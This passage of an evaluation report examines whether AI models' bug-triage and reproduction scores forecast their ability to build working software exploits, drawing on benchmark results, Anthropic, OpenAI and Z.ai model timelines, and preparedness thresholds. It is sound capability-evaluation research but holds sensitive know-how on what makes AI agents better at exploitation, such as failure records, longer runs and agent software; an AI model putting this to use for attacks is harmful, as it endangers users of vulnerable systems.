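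Some of the benchmark results fit this explanation. Jang and colleagues found that agents did better when the path from the bug to the primitive was short and when tasks gave them evidence of progress along the way. Agents did worse when memory layout or the timing of operations hid that evidence. Lee and Brumley give a similar reason for the public models' relative success with V8's WebAssembly bugs (WebAssembly is a compact format for running compiled programs in a browser). They note that the relevant code is small and local, and that the route from bug to primitive is short and well documented.

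The best test of the feedback explanation is a small experiment by Fujiwara and colleagues, who gave each agent the records of its own failed attempts at eight of the hardest challenges. The success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five challenges for the first time. Seeing which strategies had failed was apparently enough to make the agents try better ones, since the records contained no new information about the original bug.

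These explanations overlap, and none of the studies separates them properly. An agent with perfect knowledge of memory would also get better feedback and break fewer of its earlier steps. Correctly explaining the bug's root cause does little to solve any of the three problems.

### Understanding and implementation, graded separately

Zhang and colleagues come closest of these studies to directly comparing diagnosis with exploit building. Their graders score three stages separately: understanding the vulnerability, devising a strategy to exploit it and implementing that strategy. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen-3.6-plus and DeepSeek-v4-flash with the same minimal software.

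A plan the graders accepted did not guarantee correct code. Sonnet 5 passed the strategy stage on 17 of 55 challenges and the implementation stage on none. Its average score fell from 0.495 to 0.295. DeepSeek and Qwen showed the same kind of drop.

The report gives results for each stage separately, without showing whether a model's implementations were better on the challenges it had understood. Sonnet 5's pass marks for implementation could not have shown this, because they were zero on every challenge. The averages might have, since failing implementations can still vary in quality.

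Zhang and colleagues also tested the link by giving models correct information and checking whether they improved. On 30 challenges, they gave each model verified facts about the vulnerability, then added a correct strategy, then an outline of the code. They scored how executable the resulting programs were. With the facts alone, the four models scored between 0.755 and 0.780. Adding the strategy changed the scores by between −0.007 and +0.030, and adding the outline made no consistent difference either. They ran each combination only once, so even the small gains may be noise. Executability is also a weak measure of success, because a program can run without exploiting anything.

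The researchers found a clearer link in a second experiment, which measured how many of the necessary facts the model put in the right places in its code. Without help, models did this for 7% of the facts. Giving them accurate facts about the objects involved raised the figure to 42%, and adding an outline of the code raised it only to 44%. Unsurprisingly, it reached 100% when the researchers also specified where each fact belonged. Correct knowledge of the bug therefore helped considerably with this one part of implementation, but models still failed to place more than half of the facts correctly.

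The third experiment concerned errors in the exploit rather than in the target program. Models identified the broad type of error in all nine cases, with or without a structured diagnosis. With the diagnosis, they traced the error to its origin in eight cases but produced an exact repair in only three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding a failure and repairing it are separate problems. Nine cases is a small sample, but the gap resembles the one between explaining the photo viewer's overflow and producing a file that exploits it.

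Only one of the 157 runs in this study captured the flag, while Fujiwara and colleagues' agents solved 39% and 57% of their challenges. Differences in the challenges and in the number of chances may help explain the low scores. The 447 revisions came from 149 runs, or three per run, while an ExploitBench agent has up to 300 turns. The results are probably a fair description of what goes wrong in a model's first few versions of an exploit, but a poor guide to what it could achieve with more time.

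### Agent software, time and memory

Part of the gap between triggering a bug and exploiting it comes from the software that runs the model. Jang and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in both Claude Code and OpenCode with the same prompts, tools and limits. On 70 matched attempts, it solved 31 in Claude Code and 20 in OpenCode. On ten Linux tasks that it solved only in Claude Code, it ran more than three times as many test programs in OpenCode but submitted an answer to the final check on only five. The conditional rates in the table above therefore describe a model together with its software.

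The software made less difference on ExploitBench. When GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own Codex instead of the common software, it built primitives inside the sandbox on 20 bugs instead of 13, and the cost per run fell from $51 to about $10. But it achieved code execution on only one bug, while Mythos Preview achieved it on 18 with the common software.

More time helps too. Fujiwara and colleagues doubled the time limit to two hours on the challenges that the agents had not solved. Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex's from 16 to 23, though the hardest memory-management and kernel challenges remained unsolved. But on the Linux tasks with a PoC, only 17 of KEX-bench's 195 failures came close to the limit on tool calls. Jang and colleagues reran five failed Windows tasks with twice as many calls and firmer instructions to persist, and one succeeded. Still, the continued runs of DeepSeek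 and MiMo showed that an agent that stops with calls left has not necessarily reached the limit of its ability.

Lee and Brumley argue that extra turns would not have got the public models past the sandbox, partly because each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before. Their own data show a smaller increase: successful Mythos Preview runs took an average of 63 turns to reach the faulty code, 139 to build a primitive inside the sandbox and 206 to build one outside. GPT-5.5 took 155 turns to build one inside, when it succeeded. A 300-turn limit leaves some room after that, but not much.

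Models may also remember the bugs. All the bugs in KEX-bench and the 41 in ExploitBench are public, and people have published explanations and exploits for many of them. The graders' random values stop an agent from copying an old exploit, but not from remembering the method. Jang and colleagues found only three bugs that were newer than the training data of any of their models, too few for a comparison. Memory could make the gap look too wide if models remembered how to trigger the bugs but not how to exploit them, or too narrow if they remembered full exploits.

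OpenAI was worried enough about this to build a second test after Astra's perfect score, using 20 serious V8 bugs from June to August 2026. Astra achieved code execution in 39.0% of attempts and Sol in 5.5%. According to the launch announcement, the 300-turn limit held Sol back, and it reached 11.5% in a test where it ran into fewer limits. Memory of the original bugs may explain some of the fall from the original scores, but the new bugs may also be harder, a few may be impossible to exploit under the rules, and Sol's earlier 78.5% probably included credit for partial progress. Still, a perfect score on ExploitBench does not mean that a model can exploit any V8 bug.

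Fujiwara and colleagues' results are the best evidence that memorization did not create the gap between triggering bugs and solving challenges. Their challenges all came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, and the agents still triggered 26 of the 28 bugs while solving 11 and 16 challenges.

### What the patch gives away

ExploitBench and KEX-bench give agents the patch, which matters more for this question than any of these effects. The 34% of Linux crashes that led to a primitive is therefore the success rate for an agent that has triggered the bug and can read the developers' fix, not for one that has diagnosed the bug from a crash. An agent starting from only a crash report would probably solve fewer tasks overall.

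Because every agent had the patch, these benchmarks can't show whether better diagnosis leads to more exploits. They do show that agents often fail even with the developers' fix and a working crash. These failures may not all have happened during construction, because an agent can have a patch without understanding it, and nobody tested whether the agents could explain the bug. An agent may have read the photo viewer's new length check, copied the test that came with it, and never realised that the extra four bytes overwrote the picture's height.

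Zhang and colleagues' ten tasks with real software suggest that this is possible. The models received a description, a sanitizer report and the patch, and only had to reproduce the crash. None of the ten attempts did so. Four inputs failed the program's format checks, and four others caused unrelated crashes.

Fujiwara and colleagues avoided the problem by withholding any patch, and their agents still found nearly every bug. But competition programs are small, and the organisers intend players to find the bug. In a large program, diagnosis might stop many more agents from reaching the later stages. The newest models can evidently manage without a patch at least sometimes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how that model found an unknown, unpatched memory-corruption bug in a widely used database system and built an exploit that ran code on the server, though one success doesn't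 show how often models can do this.

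## How quickly exploit building followed diagnosis in successive models

Triage scores can give early warning of exploit building only if it follows diagnosis after a fairly regular delay. The ideal check would be to score several successive models from one developer on both abilities, but no developer seems to have published diagnosis scores for a series of models. The closest substitutes are scores for finding and reproducing bugs, and Anthropic has published the most of these.

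### The Firefox tests of early 2026

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 6 March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. The researchers then asked the model to build exploits from the bugs it had reported. It succeeded in two cases in several hundred attempts, and both exploits worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox. The researchers concluded that Claude was much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, but that this gap was unlikely to last very long.

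In a second post on the same day, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) put the number of attempts at about 350 and called the result an "important early warning sign". Five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, had failed the same test. The researchers weren't sure why only Opus 4.6 succeeded. They suspected that its persistence and programming ability contributed, and neither of those is a triage skill.

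A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, described a benchmark the company had built from the experiment. The agent receives 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, and a stand-alone copy of the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and some other mitigations. It gets half a point for partial control of the program and a full point for code execution. Each of the 250 trials starts the agent on one category, with five trials per category. The agent may switch to other crashes, so choosing a usable one is part of the task.

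| Model | Partial control only | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 trials (4.4%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 trials (14.4%) | 2 trials (0.8%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29 trials (11.6%) | 181 trials (72.4%) |

The Mythos Preview counts also appear in the launch post by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

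Almost all of the 181 successful runs used the same two bugs, whichever crash they started from, so they are much weaker evidence than 181 separate exploits would be. This may also explain part of the leap in the score. A moderate improvement in skill could be enough for a model to exploit one of those bugs, and it would then go from almost never succeeding to succeeding from nearly any starting crash.

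Anthropic also ran a version without the crashes from those two bugs. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It achieved code execution through four different bugs overall, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and did so unreliably.

Sonnet 4.6 did better when the two best bugs were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the same pair as good candidates but could not turn them into primitives. Without them, it explored the other bugs more deeply and got further.

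If this is right, Sonnet 4.6 was already choosing bugs about as well as Mythos Preview, but its good choices did not predict whether it could build an exploit, and even lowered its score. That would be a clear case of triage ability developing before exploit-building ability. But the evidence is thin. Sonnet 4.6 had only 11 partial successes in the default test, so some of the improvement could be chance. Anthropic could test the hypothesis by having each model rank the 50 crash categories before it starts, then comparing the rankings with the bugs that led to exploits.

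### What the reproduction scores would have forecast

The same system card gives CyberGym scores, which measure how often a model reproduces a known bug on its first try. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83.

If an evaluator in March had known both older models' scores on the two tests, and that the next model would score 0.83 on CyberGym, a straight-line projection would have forecast full code execution in about 7% of the Firefox trials. That is a tenth of the rate Mythos Preview achieved. Yet the correlation between the two scores across all three models is 0.996. With so few models, one outlier is enough to produce a nearly perfect correlation, even when the early score would have been useless for forecasting the late one.

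The mismatch is only partly due to CyberGym scores approaching their maximum. Successes per failure, one measure that allows for this ceiling, rose on CyberGym from about 2.0 for Opus 4.6 to 4.9 for Mythos Preview, a factor of 2.4. On the Firefox test, the ratio rose by a factor of more than 300, though the two easy bugs probably account for much of that increase.

Even the modest rise on CyberGym is uncertain. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, its comparison chart gave Opus 4.6 a higher score of 73.8%, presumably because the test set-up had changed. That would cut Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 from 16 points to about nine.

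On the other hand, CyberGym may understate how much the early-stage abilities improved. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reported on 21 April that Mythos Preview had helped Mozilla identify 271 vulnerabilities in time for Firefox 150, about 12 times as many as Opus 4.6 had found. The two searches were separate and probably differed in scale, so the ratio doesn't measure the models alone. Still, with a harder test of the early stage, the evaluator might have seen a leap there too.

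### Crashes of increasing severity

Another Anthropic test covers early and late stages on one scale. Anthropic runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz and grades the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash to full control of what the program executes. Carlini and colleagues report one run from each of roughly 7,000 entry points.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100, but tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2, more than twice as many as either older model. It also produced a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5.

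Results at both ends of the scale therefore rose together. The older models had shown no gradual rise through the middle tiers that might have warned of this. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also had similar crash counts, although Opus 4.6 had more than three times as many partial successes on the Firefox test.

This test also makes exploit building as of April look much less advanced. Mythos Preview took full control from only about one entry point in 700, compared with 72.4% of the Firefox trials, mainly because the OSS-Fuzz agents had to find their own bugs in fully patched software. An evaluator will therefore get a different date from each test for when models became able to build exploits.

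Carlini and colleagues also describe a case in which the model judged exploitability before building exploits. They gave Mythos Preview 100 known memory-corruption bugs in the Linux kernel and asked which ones it might be able to exploit. It chose 40, then built working exploits in more than half of the attempts. That success rate is high, but the post gives no results for the 60 bugs the model rejected. If it could have exploited those at the same rate, its verdicts would have had no predictive value.

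Forescout's year-on-year results fit the expected order and cover a longer period, but they are a security vendor's own data. They also describe each round's models as a group, and a few models in the first round could already build exploits when most of the others failed at basic research. The two rounds were a year apart, which is too far apart to show whether the usual delay is two months or ten.

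### Early and late stages on the same bugs

The best data on successive models come from Anthropic's June study of N-days, vulnerabilities that a vendor has publicly fixed but that remain on devices without the update. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models the fixes for 18 bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 in the Windows kernel. They counted how many bugs each model could trigger with a proof of concept (PoC) and how many it could exploit, allowing three attempts per bug at each stage.

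| Model | Firefox PoCs (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows PoCs (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Opus 4.5 produced PoCs for only two of the Firefox bugs. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one Firefox exploit each, and the remaining models built none.

As in the V8 and kernel benchmarks, the models differed little in triggering bugs but greatly in exploiting them. Mythos Preview exploited 57% of the Firefox bugs it had triggered, and Opus 4.8 exploited 18%. With so few bugs, that difference could be due to chance. The Windows result is much harder to attribute to chance, since Mythos Preview exploited eight of 18 bugs and Opus 4.8 exploited none of 15. Opus 4.8 came close several times there, building the necessary primitives but failing to combine them.

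Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, before it released the weaker Opus 4.8, so ranking the models by ability gives a different order from ranking them by date. By ability, the PoC counts rise first (from two to 11 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8) and the exploit counts follow (from two to eight between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview), which is the kind of delay an early-warning system needs. By date, both counts reached their highest level together, with Mythos Preview. Somebody who saw only the publicly available models would have seen the rise in PoCs but not the rise in exploits that Anthropic had already seen.

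The agents had the fix in this study too, so it doesn't measure diagnosis from a crash report. But Xiao and colleagues removed the developers' tests from the fixes, so triggering a bug is better evidence of understanding it than it was on ExploitBench. They regard producing a PoC as one of the hardest steps towards an exploit, because it shows the attacker has located the bug and knows what triggers it.

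How reliably a model triggers bugs may predict exploit building better than how many bugs it can trigger at least once. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 trials on each of 18 Firefox bugs, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the bugs every time, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each triggered only one every time. That gap is much closer to the gap in exploits than the difference between 14 and 11 bugs triggered at least once. The evidence covers only three models from one company, but other evaluators could easily run the same check.

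Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows bugs as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control of the system through one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft currently calibrates its ratings to human researchers.

### Later models, to November 2026

The gap between finding and exploiting bugs remained after Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, Opus 5 identified vulnerabilities about as well as the Mythos models in the OSS-Fuzz test but exploited far fewer. On the Firefox test, it had almost as many partial successes as they did, but its rate of full success was only about halfway between Opus 4.8's and theirs. On ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when both had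 six.

*Claude Fable 5*, a blog post by the training company Data Science Dojo, gives exploit success rates of 88.4% for Fable 5, released in June, and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The post doesn't name the test, but it may be the Firefox one. If so, the publicly available Opus models improved fairly gradually, from 0.8% to 8.8% to a much higher rate with Opus 5, while Anthropic's most capable model had already jumped to 72.4% by April.

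OpenAI published a much larger result for a single model in *A thousand fewer paths to root* on 4 November. It describes an automated system for the Linux kernel with separate stages for finding bugs, validating them, assessing their exploitability and writing patches. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities and developed 948 working exploits that raise an ordinary user's privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploited bug according to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

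About 55% of the reproduced bugs led to an exploit. Among the tests on real software, this is the largest set of bugs with public counts of both reproductions and exploits. It shows that the strongest models no longer have most of the work left to do after reproducing a kernel bug. We can't compare the rate directly with the 34% on KEX-bench, where older models had to build a specified primitive for a bug that someone else had chosen. We also don't know whether the other 776 bugs were unexploitable or just too hard for this model. Because the figures cover one model at one time, we can't use them to measure the delay between diagnosis and exploit building.

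The third recent result comes from GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of the model. Mozilla publishes its security fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and GLM 5.3 used these fixes to attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than 48 hours, cost about $1,000 in computing, and produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer.

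This task included a good deal of triage. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise which changes mattered and choose its own route. The first bug was often not enough, and all the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished vulnerability. Ament and colleagues describe one attempt in which the model diagnosed crashes and dropped failed approaches as it added further stages. This supports the idea that exploit builders use diagnosis throughout their work, but Epoch AI did not score diagnosis separately.

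GLM 5.3 can exploit one major browser, but similar attacks on Chrome failed even though the researchers spent around $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or stronger open-weight models might succeed.

### How much warning there was

A lead time can be measured from several possible start dates to several possible end dates. A developer may have a capable model for weeks before publishing any results, and the public may get access much later or not at all. The table lists the dates, all in 2026, for the three developers whose records allow a rough estimate.

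| Developer | Earlier result, published | Stronger model existed by | Exploit result published | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March: Opus 4.6 finds 22 Firefox flaws and builds two exploits | 24 February | 7 April | 9 June |
| Z.ai | May: GLM-5.1 triggers 13 V8 bugs and fully exploits none | 14 August | 29 October, by Epoch AI | About 28 August |
| OpenAI | May: GPT-5.5 triggers 27 V8 bugs and fully exploits none | 4 November | 4 November | Not by 5 November |

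Anthropic's two publications were 32 days apart, but its staff had begun using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, ten days before the post about Opus 4.6 appeared. The early version may not have had all the abilities of the final one. Even so, an outsider who began counting from the March post would have started after the stronger model already existed.

The public had more time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model of the Mythos class, with safeguards against misuse on 9 June, the date of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The release came 95 days after the March warning and 63 days after the April announcement.

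Whether CyberGym gave warning, and how early, also depends on the score chosen as the threshold. Opus 4.5 scored 0.51 in late 2025, so a threshold of 0.5 would have given warning a few months before Mythos Preview. With a threshold of 0.65, the warning would have come with the February models, in the same month that Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview. A threshold of 0.8 would have given no warning, because Mythos Preview was the first of these models to reach it. Anthropic's accounts of Opus 4.5's performance also disagree. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that it was close to solving all of CyberGym, which is hard to reconcile with 0.51 unless they were counting repeated attempts.

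Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about three months after GLM-5.1's results in May. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. Epoch AI published its results in October, about two months after the weights became public. However, the May results concern V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the October results concern Firefox. On Chrome, Z.ai's models had still not built an exploit in Epoch AI's tests at least five months after GLM-5.1 triggered bugs in V8.

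The OpenAI interval of about five and a half months is even less meaningful. ExploitGym's results, also from May, show GPT-5.5 exploiting 22 kernel bugs. The public record for the kernel therefore begins after the ability had appeared, so it provides no earlier date from which to measure a delay.

Cheng and colleagues, who had excellent access to the data, also misjudged the timing. On 22 May they predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to 12 months, but Fable 5 came out 18 days later. They may have meant models without strong safeguards, but GLM 5.3 was available about three months after the forecast, and it was at least good enough to build full attacks on Firefox.

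For open-weight models, the exploit results of closed models offered a better warning. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Adding four to seven months to the April announcement of Mythos Preview predicts a matching open-weight model between August and November, and GLM 5.3 appeared in late August. GLM 5.3 may not match Mythos Preview, so the forecast may have been less accurate than it looks.

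Even three sound intervals would be a weak basis for predicting the next one. If nothing about the process changes over time, the next interval has a one in four chance of being shorter than all three. An evaluator would need 19 comparable intervals to reduce that chance to 5%. In practice, the process does change, because developers release models faster and test them differently, and each company's successive models share much of their data and methods. The record supports the claim that models usually trigger many bugs before they can exploit many, but not a claim about how many weeks will pass between the two.

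### Whether general ability would have predicted the leap

Anthropic did not set out to train Mythos Preview to build exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic also says it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks. If general ability drives both triage and exploit building, an index of general ability might have predicted the April jump as well as CyberGym did.

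Anthropic has an index, adapted from an Epoch AI method, that places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's score reflects how hard the tests are that it can pass. Anthropic found that the scores of its best models had recently been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the recent period began. Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, although the error bars were large because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it.

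The index therefore showed roughly what CyberGym did, that this model was an unusually large improvement, and it had the same weaknesses. Anthropic calculated both scores from tests of Mythos Preview itself, so neither came before the exploit results. An evaluator who extended the index's earlier trend would have underestimated the model's general ability, and probably its exploit building too. No published formula converts an index score into an expected number of exploits.

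Opus 4.7 is the best example of a security test predicting exploit building better than general ability does. The Decoder reports that Anthropic experimentally tried to reduce the model's cyber abilities during training, while its coding improved a great deal. A forecast based on general ability would have had Opus 4.7 building more exploits than Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 did worse on ExploitGym. CyberGym was closer to that result, with nearly equal scores of 73.1% for Opus 4.7 and 73.8% for Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence, because Opus 4.7 also gave up early and ran at a lower effort setting. Still, it suggests that a general index is least reliable when a developer deliberately trains a model to be better or worse at security work.

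Opus 5's exploit results are harder to predict from tests of the early stages, because it matched the Mythos models at finding vulnerabilities but exploited far fewer. A general index would have predicted that gap better if it ranked Opus 5 clearly below the Mythos models. To compare the two predictors fairly, a researcher would need general, diagnosis and exploit scores for a few dozen models, and would have to make each forecast before seeing the exploit result.

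Extrapolating from general trends has not become more reliable. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's public index, again above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

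## Triage scores as early warning for cyber capability thresholds

Developers tie safeguards to particular levels of cyber ability. Where they set those levels and when the safeguards must be ready determine what a warning has to predict and how early it has to come.

### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber attacks. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model reaches the higher one, Critical, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets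 given only a high-level goal.

A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs safeguards against misuse before release, while one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development. A test of the finished model can therefore be early enough for the High safeguards but is too late for the Critical ones, so a warning about the Critical threshold would have to come from testing the previous model or an unfinished version of the new one.

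OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. Slower investigations, such as attacks by human experts, can then confirm or overturn the result. An indicative threshold is thus closer to a provisional finding than to an early warning, and the main text of the framework has no separate alert level below High or Critical. However, OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. For AI systems that improve themselves, the framework labels one sign of Critical ability a leading indicator and another a lagging one, but it makes no such distinction for cyber attacks.

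In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework. OpenAI's September assessment of GPT-6 Astra still used the 2025 definition of Critical.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 called for early-warning tests with an alert threshold, set to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. A model would reach one such level if it helped enough with high-impact cyber attacks to cut their cost by about a factor of ten. Google reported later that year that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for this level but not the level itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 had no formal threshold for cyber attack capability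 but listed it for continued assessment. Both companies have since revised these policies. Without a formal threshold, evaluators have to choose what a warning should predict.

Even a formal threshold can be hard to use as a target. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also points out that AI could greatly help human attackers before it automates their work. For example, someone skilled at building exploits might mainly need help understanding crashes. In that case, a model that could only do triage would already add to the danger, and its triage score would directly measure part of the harm.

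### The warnings OpenAI acted on

OpenAI has warned about its own models' cyber abilities at least twice. In December 2025, its evidence included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a secret string. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

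OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company had retired those exercises by September because its models had saturated them. The exercises had given useful warning about the High threshold, but about nine months later they could not inform the decision about the Critical threshold.

The second alarm came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, after a few days of new test results and expert assessments. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

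The 25 days between the warning and the final assessment gave OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards before release. But OpenAI had already built Astra, and the model presumably had most of the ability when the warning came, so the warning did not give advance notice of the ability itself.

None of the cyber tests in Astra's system card scores how well a model diagnoses a crash it is given. The closest is SEC-bench Pro, which covers 183 vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The agent must find a flaw and submit a proof of concept (PoC), and the grader checks that the PoC depends on the intended root cause. OpenAI found the public grader too inaccurate at this and added a second AI agent, which reads the record of the run and tests whether repairing the relevant source files stops the PoC from working. OpenAI therefore counts finding and triggering bugs as evidence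 of cyber ability, and uses diagnosis only to grade the PoC.

The card also includes SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, or working out how a program operates without its source code. Diagnosing a crash takes some of the same skills, although the test doesn't involve crashes. With four attempts at each of 262 tasks, Astra solved 99.2% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%. The test was new to OpenAI's system cards, but Astra's score already left almost no room to measure a better model.

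Direct attempts to build exploits probably influenced the decision more. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some production mitigations, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

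Irregular, an outside testing company, got a less alarming result. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI had let Astra use up to 64 helper agents, which may explain some of the difference between the two companies' results. Since direct tests of the same model can produce different results on whether it defeats hardened targets, a triage score is unlikely to predict exactly when a model crosses such a threshold.

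### Judging triage as a warning measure

A measure for a cyber threshold should warn people early enough to act, rarely miss a dangerous model, and raise few enough false alarms that people keep acting on it. Its scores should also have room to rise as models improve and be hard to distort.

Past results give some support to using triage scores as an early warning. Models have usually triggered many bugs before they could exploit many, but nobody has published diagnosis scores for a series of models. The known intervals between early and late abilities are as long as months, but in at least one case an outsider would have seen the later ability first. Triage tests are also cheap enough for a developer to run every week on unfinished versions of a model, which makes it less likely that a dangerous ability will appear between two rounds of testing.

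How often a triage test would miss a model that can build exploits depends on the score the evaluator chooses to trigger a warning. That score should be much lower than seems intuitive, because a model that diagnoses only a fifth of bugs may still find one it understands well enough to exploit.

A low setting makes false alarms common. The best models now find and trigger most of the bugs in many tests, and if they diagnose bugs equally well, every new model from a leading developer will set off the alarm. People would soon treat it as a formality. False alarms are tolerable if each one leads only to a more demanding test. But the 2025 framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until suitable safeguards have been specified, and no company is likely to do that because of a triage score.

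Saturation is easier to deal with for diagnosis than for many other abilities. Crash reports that do not name the faulty function are much harder to diagnose than those that do, so a test made up of the harder reports would leave more room for improvement. But that test may be less relevant to building exploits. If exploit builders rarely need to trace a crash through five distant parts of a program, a model could keep improving at this for a year without becoming more dangerous.

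The biggest weakness of triage scores as an early warning is that training can distort their relationship to exploit scores. Developers have good reasons to train models for defensive triage and to train them to refuse exploit work, and either kind of training can change one score without changing the other.

### An alarm rule applied to ExploitBench

ExploitBench's counts from May 2026 show how a simple alarm would have performed. Triggering a bug has to serve as the measure of triage, and it is a poor one because the agents had the developers' patch and were not asked to explain the bug.

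An evaluator could flag any model that triggers at least 20 of the 41 bugs. Two other rules sound stricter: one requires primitives inside the browser engine's sandbox on at least 10 bugs, and the other requires a primitive outside the sandbox on at least one. The table applies all three rules to Lee and Brumley's main experiment and to the version in which they prompted the agents to keep working.

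| Rule | Flagged in the main experiment | Flagged with prompts to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers at least 20 bugs | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6 |
| Primitives inside the sandbox on at least 10 bugs | The same five | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
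| A primitive outside the sandbox on at least one bug | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |

Only Mythos Preview achieved code execution in the main experiment. The 20-bug rule therefore flagged the one dangerous model and raised four false alarms. Its precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 20%, and its recall (the share of dangerous models it flagged) was 100%. Under OpenAI's framework, tests should be high on both.

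Flagging all nine models would also have caught Mythos Preview, with a precision of 11%, so the rule is only modestly better than no rule. Perfect recall on one dangerous model is very weak evidence, because a rule that catches only half of such models would still catch a single one half the time.

Requiring primitives inside the sandbox made no difference in the main experiment, even though building them is a later stage of exploit construction. The rule about primitives outside the sandbox did better, with one correct alarm and one false one.

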